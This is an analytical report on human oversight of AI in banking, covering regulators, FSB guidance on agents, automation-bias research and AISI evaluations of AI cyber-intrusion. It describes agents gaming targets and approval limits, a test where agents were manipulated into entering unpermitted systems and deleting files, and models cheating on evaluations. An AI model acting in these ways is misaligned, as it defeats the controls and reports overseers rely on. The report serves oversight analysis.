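The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the supervisor of its whole financial sector, proposed its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and agents. MAS took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed giving firms twelve months to adapt after it issued the final text, so the guidelines would take full effect in 2027 at the earliest.

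MAS expects a firm first to identify where it uses AI and keep an inventory. The firm then rates each use by its potential impact, the complexity of the technology and how much the firm relies on it. As with the OCC's four tiers, a firm that overstates its human review could rate a system too low. Throughout the system's life, the firm should apply controls including human oversight, testing, monitoring, fairness and supplier management. These controls should be stronger for more important uses. The board and senior management are accountable for the whole arrangement.

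MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm cannot be fined just for departing from them. But MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk, and that assessment affects how closely it supervises the firm. The guidelines would therefore carry more weight than the US agencies' April guidance, since departing from that guidance does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Singapore's older *FEAT Principles* (2018), on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, encourage firms to let customers appeal against decisions made with AI, but do not give them a legal right to do so.

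| Place | What human oversight has to achieve | Who checks it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Competent people with authority can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | The provider first, then the national financial supervisor; the ECB separately examines large banks' risks | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027; banking and data protection rules already apply |
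| United Kingdom | No general AI-specific standard; review has to support sound models and good customer outcomes | The PRA for model risk, the FCA for conduct | Existing rules apply; the FCA has added examples of practice |
| Singapore | Oversight in proportion to impact, complexity and reliance | MAS | Proposed guidelines with a planned twelve-month transition; older principles apply |

### The same lending system in three places

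Suppose a bank uses the same lending system in Frankfurt, London and Singapore. A generative tool summarises each applicant's accounts, a model scores the application, and a credit officer confirms the result in about a minute. In each city, two bakers each apply for a loan equivalent to $150,000 to buy new ovens. One owns her bakery through a company, and the other trades in his own name.

In Frankfurt, the second baker is a natural person, so from December 2027 the scoring model appears to be high-risk when the bank uses it on him. The bank would need trained overseers for his application, and he could ask for an explanation of the system's role if the bank refused him. The AI Act gives the first baker's company neither protection, even though the model, the loan and the officer are the same. A bank would probably apply the same oversight to both rather than run two processes, but the Act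 does not require it to.

The summarising tool is harder to classify because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. A tool that copies revenue figures from accounts may be exempt. If so, Article 14 would cover the scoring model that relied on the wrong figure in the original bakery's application, but not the tool that introduced the error. The officer overseeing the model would catch the mistake only if they also checked the model's inputs.

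In London, the legal form of the bakery matters less than the size and purpose of the loan. Business loans above £25,000 generally fall outside the FCA's consumer credit rules, so neither baker could rely on the Consumer Duty. The PRA would still examine whether the bank understands its model and controls its credit risk. If the second baker wanted £10,000 for a family holiday instead, the FCA would have a direct interest in how the bank treated him.

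Singapore's proposed guidelines would cover both bakers and both pieces of software in the same way. MAS could ask why the bank considers one minute enough and whether officers ever change a result. It could also examine the whole process, from accounts to decision, more freely than an authority enforcing Article 14. However, neither baker could use the guidelines to force the bank to reconsider.

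If the officer always follows the score in her one-minute reviews, an EU court could treat the score as an automated decision, and a British court could find that she was not meaningfully involved in the decision. In either Frankfurt or London, the second baker could then ask for a person to review his case properly. The bank would need more than the officer's signature to show what she did in that minute.

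### The FSB's twelve practices as a common reference

The FSB's sound practices are the closest these authorities have to a shared text on banks' use of AI. Officials from national bank supervisors led the work. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, heads the workstream that produced the practices, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the committee above it. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the practices as bringing together expectations that were already emerging among major financial regulators.

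Four of the twelve practices concern governance across the firm, such as the board's responsibilities, and eight concern particular AI systems from selection to retirement. The FSB calls them a menu and says they do not establish an international standard. A small firm, or one with only low-risk uses, may choose the relevant practices and adapt them. A bank in Frankfurt could follow all twelve and still breach the AI Act, because following them does not exempt a firm from local law.

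The FSB's practices and Article 14 of the EU AI Act have much in common on human oversight, including a concern about automation bias. The FSB's advice covers more systems, because it also applies to fraud detection, trading and loans to companies. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it for human oversight. The FSB can only advise a bank that is buying a system to check beforehand whether the supplier has done so and how far the supplier's staff will review new versions. A small bank buying from a very large AI company may not get a useful answer.

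The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and invited comments until 22 July. One of its seven questions was whether the practices balanced the risks of AI in general against those of newer forms such as agents. The final text of 15 October is firmer about agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB attributed this to the comments, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

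| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final text, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to think of an agent | As agents spread, adapt staff controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals unexpectedly |
| Intensity of oversight | Choose its form and frequency to suit the use | More intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses |
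| Human approval | Define which actions need approval, such as high-risk ones or steps outside the agent's scope | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Contact with other systems | Define it, and limit it where appropriate until the firm is confident that it is safe | Use secure environments, for example isolated ones; where isolation is impossible, limit contact with systems, networks and other agents |

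### Why agents are no longer "synthetic employees"

The comparison with employees had some practical value. A bank gives each employee an identity, a manager and access only to the systems the job requires, and it can withdraw that access. The draft recommended similar controls for agents, including individual identifiers and the minimum permissions needed for each task. A bank can apply these controls without thinking of the agent as an employee.

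Comparing an AI agent to a junior colleague gives a misleading impression of the agent's judgement. An employee told to reduce the number of overdue loans knows that the bank wants customers to pay. An agent with the same instruction might extend every repayment date, which would meet the target and conceal the losses. A manager who saw the agent as a junior colleague might not think to forbid this.

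An agent's abilities can also change faster than an employee's. The final report warns that this may happen when an agent gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If a bank tests an agent that can only read invoices, it learns little about what the agent will do once it is connected to the payment system.

The final text's approval triggers make the draft's approach more definite. The draft suggested that one or two people approve payments above a certain value. It also suggested having a person carry out payments instead of giving an agent direct access to the payment system. A risk-based trigger could include other warning signs, such as a new payee or recently changed bank details. This would let the employee who approves 600 payments a day spend most of her time on the few that warrant a phone call.

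Triggers also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose them in advance. An agent with a $10,000 limit could split a $15,000 payment into two, perhaps only because it found that smaller payments went through faster. The payment system should therefore enforce the limit and add up related payments. If the agent has to notice when it needs approval, the control depends on the agent's judgement, which is what the control is supposed to check.

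The final text also supports banning some actions outright, such as those that exceed the bank's risk appetite. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026) reports that banks should train and deploy agents in secure environments, such as ones with no network connection, where an agent can use only data and tools downloaded beforehand. This suits an agent that analyses old loan files, but one that pays suppliers or blocks fraudulent transfers has to reach live systems. For many of the most consequential uses, the bank will therefore depend on the weaker option of limiting the agent's connections.

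A case in the report supports this caution. Before any customers were affected, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. The case is good evidence for testing agents adversarially, though one firm's test does not show how often such attempts would succeed.

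The draft accepted that people cannot do all the monitoring, and that some of it may need to be continuous or carried out by AI, with the firm and its staff still accountable. The final text's call for more intensive human oversight therefore need not mean more approvals. A bank could instead have experienced staff set tighter limits and investigate unusual behaviour, which would probably achieve more than asking them to approve more requests.

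### Responses to the consultation

The FSB (2026) received comments from insurers' groups, AI organisations and banking associations in several countries, including the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026).

The FSB also asked whether its case studies gave firms insights they could act on. A control that works at one bank may be unnecessary at another, and a supervisor could easily mistake an example in a case study for a minimum requirement. If one bank has analysts approve every fraud rule that an AI agent writes, for instance, an examiner might expect the same of a bank that tests the rules automatically and can reverse them within seconds, even though the second bank's arrangement could be safer.

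The FSB kept its sound practices for responsible AI adoption voluntary in the final text. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* had described the draft practices as ones firms can consider adopting. But the draft also "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them. Skadden thinks the practices are likely to influence supervision, and advises financial institutions to consider comparing their own governance with them.

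Voluntary guidelines on AI could put much more pressure on a bank in Singapore than on one in the United States. An examiner at the Monetary Authority of Singapore could take a bank's departure from the guidelines into account when judging its risk. An examiner at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency would have to connect the departure to a violation of law or a material financial risk before issuing a formal finding.

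*Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also broadly agreed with the draft FSB report's account of benefits and risks, though it had reservations. It called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", a qualification that matters for human oversight because some problems are visible only across banks. A credit officer in Frankfurt can notice that a model has misjudged one baker, and her bank can notice that it misjudges many, but neither can see that twenty other banks use the same model and are refusing the same people. A supervisor has to look for that across the banks it oversees.

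## How well do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Authorities in the United States, Europe and Asia rely on people inside the bank to notice when an AI system is wrong. In experiments, people often follow a wrong suggestion, although they do better when they have information of their own and a reason to use it. Even an attentive reviewer can read only a limited number of cases a day, and this limit matters more as banks hand work to AI agents.

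### Attention and automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output, as when the credit officer approves the bakery's loan based on the misread revenue. It can also lead her to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Even a diligent reviewer can make these mistakes, because if the tool was right the last 200 times, checking the accounts again seems like a waste of time, and usually is.

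*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how well people tell an AI system's good suggestions from its bad ones. On 122 questions where the system had low confidence, some participants saw its two most likely answers and others worked without help. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the system was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance. Of the participants who saw the suggestions, 77% adopted the system's answer when it was correct, and 61% adopted it when it was incorrect.

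People who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one only 28.9% of the time. The questions were hard and did not concern finance, so these percentages are weak evidence of how loan officers would perform. But noticing that a system is wrong is a different skill from knowing the right answer. A credit officer who distrusts an estimated default risk of 2% still has to decide whether the true figure is nearer 4% or 20%.

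In an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, so they did not filter out the bias. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". These accounts can both be true if the professionals paid little attention to either system. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove it.

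An analyst who reads only an AI agent's reasons for a decision may become more confident in it without judging it any better, although banks often hope that explanations will help reviewers. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigated cases and could depart from a conventional fraud model's verdict if it gave reasons. A coherent rationale led to misplaced confidence and was not evidence that the agent had judged better than the model.

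A more accurate system can also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a 2022 experiment in which recruiters were more likely to leave the work to the AI when its advice was very good. Dell'Acqua concluded that people and AI together may sometimes do best with a weaker system. Few banks would choose a less accurate fraud model to keep their analysts attentive, but they should not assume that a better model with the same analysts will make fewer mistakes overall.

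*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of a reviewer's effort, although its reviewer was an AI model, not a person. The model checked briefs for a client and could look up the figures in them. When the experimenter told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it had the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Throughout the experiment, whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

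The study tested a single model whose instructions stated the cost of checking, so it cannot show how often people would behave this way. It does suggest that a bank should tell its reviewers the system's measured error rate on the bank's own cases. The document tool in the FSB's case study extracted data with "over 80%" accuracy. A credit officer told by the supplier that such a tool is 99% accurate will probably check too few accounts.

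### When human review helps

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports another experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations. The combination made them think again, reduced gender bias and helped them find connections in the data that they had overlooked.

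This result seems to conflict with the one on fraud, where a good explanation misled reviewers. The reason may be that an explanation gives the reviewer a claim to test, which helps only if she has the facts to test it against. If the tool's explanation for rating the bakery low-risk is that revenue rose by a fifth, an officer with the accounts open can refute it in a minute if it is wrong. Without the accounts, she can't check the claim, so the explanation only gives her another reason to agree with the tool.

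Experienced reviewers may also interpret the same facts differently from an AI system. *Second Opinions* examines a lender where people reviewed interest rates set by AI, and compares borrowers whose visible credit profiles were identical. Human review led to significantly higher rates, and the reviewers' changes predicted later defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers had noticed real risk. But they may also have raised rates to protect themselves, or because they were unsure how to interpret the AI's recommendation, and such caution would make loans more expensive for sound borrowers too.

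Human reviewers sometimes know things that an AI system does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. The equivalent in a bank might be a credit officer who knows that roadworks will close a bakery's street for six months.

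Results in this research depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something like their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to check the system's output.

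This is somewhat encouraging for banks, because a credit officer is an expert doing her real job. But if the bank pays her by the number of applications she clears, her incentives resemble those of the online workers, and the laboratory results may describe her quite well. The research therefore supports the FSB's decision to treat incentive as a separate condition.

A bank can also change what the reviewer sees first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, another group of participants answered parts of a question without seeing the system's answers and showed no comparable sign of overreliance. The bank could similarly have the officer enter the bakery's revenue from the accounts before she sees the summary. She would catch the misreading almost automatically, but each application would take longer.

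### How many decisions people can check

Suppose an agent decides whether to release payments that a bank's filters have held. It makes 50,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or five a day. A reviewer needs two minutes per decision and works seven hours a day. The table compares three ways of using reviewers, assuming they catch every error in the decisions they review. In the third, the bank has learned that four of the five daily mistakes are among the 1,000 payments to new payees.

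| What people review | Hours a day | Reviewers | Errors they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 decisions | 1,667 | 238 | 5 a day |
| A random 1% (500 decisions) | 17 | 2 to 3 | 1 every 20 days |
| All 1,000 payments to new payees | 33 | 5 | 4 a day |

Full review would cost the bank much of what it hoped to save with the agent. The work would also be tedious, since each of the 238 reviewers would check 210 decisions a day and encounter a wrong one about once every 48 working days. Automation bias would be hard to resist under those conditions, so the assumption of a perfect reviewer is least believable under full review, even though that arrangement looks the safest.

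Random sampling takes little reviewer time, but on average it finds only one error in 20 days, during which the agent makes 100. The chance that 20 days of sampling find no errors is about 37%, and a manager who sees none for a month may conclude that the agent no longer needs watching.

*Counting the Bandages* proposes that a bank willing to accept an error rate of *q* should see roughly 3/*q* clean audits in a row before it stops reviewing a kind of task. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. For a tolerance of one in 10,000, the bank needs 30,000 clean audits, or 60 days of the 1% sample. If the supplier updates the model on day 40, the earlier audits were of a system the bank no longer uses.

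Sampling is much better at catching sudden, widespread failures. If an update raised the error rate to one in 100, the same sample would contain about five errors on the first day. A bank could sensibly use sampling to detect such failures and look for rare, expensive mistakes in other ways.

Reviewing the payments to new payees takes five people and finds most of the errors. Efficiency of this kind makes the risk-based triggers in the FSB's final text, which determine when an agent should seek approval, attractive. But the bank has to know where errors cluster, and that may change. A fraudster who learns that the bank checks new payees will try to change the account details of an existing payee. The bank therefore still needs to review a random sample of payments to find out whether its triggers cover the ones where errors cluster.

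Reviewers may also take longer over real cases and miss more errors. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes that analysts take a median of six minutes per case and refuse 85% of fraudulent payments when a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% when the victim has been tricked into paying. These figures are assumed, not measured. If they were right for this bank, the staff needed for full review would rise to about 714, and a reviewer who caught 55% of errors would find one every 36 days in the 1% sample.

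The calculation also treats each decision as a single thing to check. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB warns in a draft that an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and that any of them can go wrong. If an agent takes 200 steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake. An agent that opened the wrong customer's file on step 30 may still make a correct payment, and a person who checks only the payment will not discover the breach of privacy. The FSB accepts in the draft that another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor the steps.

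### Reviewing rules instead of transactions

One way around the problem is for analysts to approve the agent's detection rules instead of single payments, as they do at the bank in the FSB's fraud case. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking before its staff built the agent. The FSB reports that fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025.

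Analysts can check every rule because their work grows with the number of rules, not the number of payments. If the agent proposes ten rules a day and an analyst needs two hours to examine each, three analysts can check them all, whether the bank handles one million payments a day or ten million. Ordinary software then applies the approved rules to every payment in the same way.

A rule is also easier to judge than a payment. An analyst looking at a single transfer of $900 to a new payee may be unable to tell whether it is a scam. But she can test a proposed rule on last month's payments, since the bank already knows which of them were fraudulent in many cases, and count how many frauds it would have stopped and how many honest customers it would have blocked. She can then apply the rule to a small share of new payments first, and withdraw it if complaints rise.

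Mistakes in a rule do more harm, however, because the software repeats them. A rule that wrongly blocks one payment in 1,000 would stop 5,000 legitimate payments a day at a bank that handles five million. The analysts must also judge how new rules combine with hundreds of old ones. Testing a rule on past payments cannot show how well it will detect a scam that nobody has tried yet.

The case is good evidence that this kind of review is practical, but weaker evidence that the analysts catch the agent's errors. Fraud losses might have fallen for other reasons, and the FSB does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected or how many bad ones they let through. The method also works only when the agent's work can be expressed as a rule. If an agent reads each customer's email and decides whether to refund a fee, reviewers can approve only the limits on what it may refund in advance.

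### Doubts among firms and regulators

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with large and smaller banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (February 2026) records that agentic AI had "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop. Several participants also thought that firms could not sustain their traditional way of validating models, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems.

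The trade press article *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) describes the firms' controls as under strain. The "breaking down" in its headline goes further than the Bank's own summary, which reports a challenge to the concept but no example of a failed review. The firms also have an interest in reducing human review, because it is expensive and slows their projects, but the arithmetic above suggests that their objection about volume is sound.

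The Bank and the FCA also convene a separate group of industry experts and academics, which reached similar views. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for 9 February record that members expect human-in-the-loop review to become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office into markets. One member thought errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would need to monitor a system's parts in real time, not only its outputs. In the June minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on human-in-the-loop review although it may be impractical in some contexts. They suggested more wargaming, in which people simulate a crisis to see how a system responds.

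Executives at the Bank of England and an international standard-setting body have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's May article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process instead. The FSB's June draft likewise lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI.

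None of these statements calls for banks to remove people from important decisions, and in its final text the FSB asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk agents. A bank could satisfy both by taking its reviewers off routine approvals so that they have more time for the cases and controls where their judgement matters.

### Code that people no longer read line by line

Software raises the same problem, since an error in a bank's code can affect every customer. The FSB's draft describes a large insurer that used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025, with about 80% of its developers adopting the tool. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, the insurer would need about 13 full-time reviewers to read all of it. It could afford that, but if the output grew tenfold, it would need 130 reviewers, and they would probably become as inattentive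 as the payment reviewers.

Reviewers who read code line by line can also miss faults in how parts of a program interact. New code that rounds interest to the nearest cent may be correct by itself and still cause losses if older code has already rounded the same amount. Developers find many such faults by running automated tests, an advantage over credit officers, who cannot make the same loan repeatedly to see what happens. But if the AI tool that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Reviewers then do better to spend their limited time on the tests and on the code that can move money.

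### Staff who can still do the work by hand

Reviewers usually learn to recognise a bad credit proposal by writing proposals and having them corrected. Once AI writes the first draft, new staff lose much of that practice. At the same insurer, front-line staff send underwriters about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary client assessments. Underwriters used to spend a day on a simple case and up to three days on a complex one. The AI system now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it. Those who wrote assessments for years can use that experience when reviewing the drafts, but their successors will have seen mostly finished assessments.

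Researchers have yet to establish how much skill financial firms are losing this way. The survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked firms how important human review of AI output would be and how they expected AI to affect their hiring of entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years. If firms hire fewer juniors, they may later lack experienced reviewers, but hiring plans do not show whether today's staff can still do the work. In June, some members of the Bank of England's consortium feared that the pace of AI development could worsen existing skills gaps.

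The loss would matter most when a bank has to switch a system off. In the example above, the bank would need 238 people to take over the agent's 50,000 daily decisions, even if each decision took only two minutes. It no longer employs those people and could not train replacements quickly. In February, members of the consortium raised a related worry that using a kill switch to stop a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. If managers know that nobody can do the work by hand, they will hesitate to use the switch.

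A bank can preserve some of its reviewers' skill by having them decide a small share of cases without seeing the AI's answer. This takes time, but it also produces independent decisions to compare with the system's. It would not supply the other 200 people, so the bank still needs a plan for which payments to handle first.

### What override rates can and cannot show

Examiners and managers often look at the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer changes the system's recommendation. Banks can collect it easily, but it does not show whether the changes were right. Suppose two credit officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each officer overrides the system 50 times. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one corrected all 50 errors and the other changed only recommendations that were right.

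| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 90 |

Suppose a bank's AI system makes 50 mistakes. Officer A's review cuts the number to 20, but Officer B's raises it to 90, so the bank would have done better without Officer B's review. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. The most demanding kind of oversight they describe requires people to correct bad outputs while leaving good ones alone.

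Overrides can also be unfair to particular groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model flags uncertain predictions for a person to decide. In its most troubling scenario, the model rates an applicant as low-risk, with some uncertainty, and the human lender refuses the loan. If such refusals fall mainly on members of a protected group, human review has made discrimination worse. A count of overrides would not distinguish these refusals from cases where a lender with local knowledge might approve an applicant whom the model misjudged because it had little data on people like her.

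*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses more informative measures. It records a person's own decision before showing the AI's, then examines the cases where the two differ. Among these cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the person refuses to switch to. Officer B would probably score badly on both, but a bank can calculate them only if it knows which answers were right.

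Lenders often don't know how well their loan officers catch an AI system's errors. If an officer refuses a loan that the system recommended, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A default doesn't prove that approving a loan was a mistake either, because some sound loans fail. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* partly avoids this problem by comparing the profit on loans that officers approved in 2024 with the hypothetical profit on the terms the AI had recommended. The comparison includes gains from a better loan amount or interest rate as well as from a better decision to lend. It can't be made for applicants the officers turned away, and profit would not reveal unfair treatment.

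Override rates are still useful for deciding whose decisions to review. If two officers receive similar cases and one overrides the AI system ten times as often as the other, someone should read a sample of both officers' files.

A bank can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting test cases among the real ones. It might add 100 loan applications with known mistakes, such as a misread revenue figure for a bakery, and make sure that none leads to a real loan. If reviewers catch 70, the bank can estimate that they catch 70% of mistakes of that kind, give or take about nine percentage points. The test works only as long as reviewers cannot tell planted cases from real ones, and it covers only the kinds of error the bank has thought of.

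## How good are AI systems at cyber intrusion, and how have financial authorities responded?

Planted test cases help little with security flaws in software, because the people who wrote and reviewed the code usually don't know the flaws are there. During 2026, AI models became better than most experts at finding such flaws and using them to break into networks. Banks can use these models to repair their own systems, but criminals can also use them to attack banks.

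### Mythos and its restricted release

On 7 April Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take control of a machine. Within a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

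Two of these flaws show the limits of human review. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The other had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The code of both programs is public, so any expert could have read it. Reviewers missed the flaws even though they had all the material, unlike a credit officer who reads only a summary.

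Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including only one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted important software to be repaired before attackers had a comparable model. Most banks had to wait, and European banks and regulators were frustrated at their limited access, according to Khaleej Times. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

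The restriction gained little time. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Anthropic's restricted model.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, the model must carry out an intrusion from start to finish on a simulated computer network, so an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

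No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Today reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos on the hardest set. Neither model was clearly ahead, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between Mythos's two reported scores.

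AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

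A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance could easily explain a rise from three to six in so few attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, which is better evidence of progress.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weaknesses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario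 TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected the range to withstand every public model released in 2026.

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run.

| Model | Range | Completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
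| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

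The models received a goal but no advice on how to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, needed 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

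### What the tests left out

For a bank, the most important thing missing from Zero Energy is a security team. A large bank has staff who watch its network and can disconnect a machine that behaves strangely. The range's automated protection was running, but nobody responded to what it detected. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The median attack took 15 hours, so such a team would have time to act if someone was watching overnight and at weekends.

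A setup error also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once someone has opened a way in, for example by tricking an employee, than of how often it could get in by itself. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

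AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse to help with attacks. It had also disabled one of Windows' protections for technical reasons and used security updates from before September 2026. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person directing the model could improve them.

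Some high scores in these tests may also reflect shortcuts. In July, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its *Blog*. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the test has not shown that it could succeed elsewhere. But cheating is harder to distinguish from skill in security than in most subjects, because attackers also look for configuration mistakes, which are common in real networks.

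Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI system.

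### Comparisons with human experts

The most direct contest between people and AI took place in April 2025, when the training company Hack The Box gave AI teams and 403 human teams the same challenges. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and matched the human teams on simple, one-step problems, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The human teams did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. These results are already out of date, because models have since completed far longer sequences of steps on AISI's ranges.

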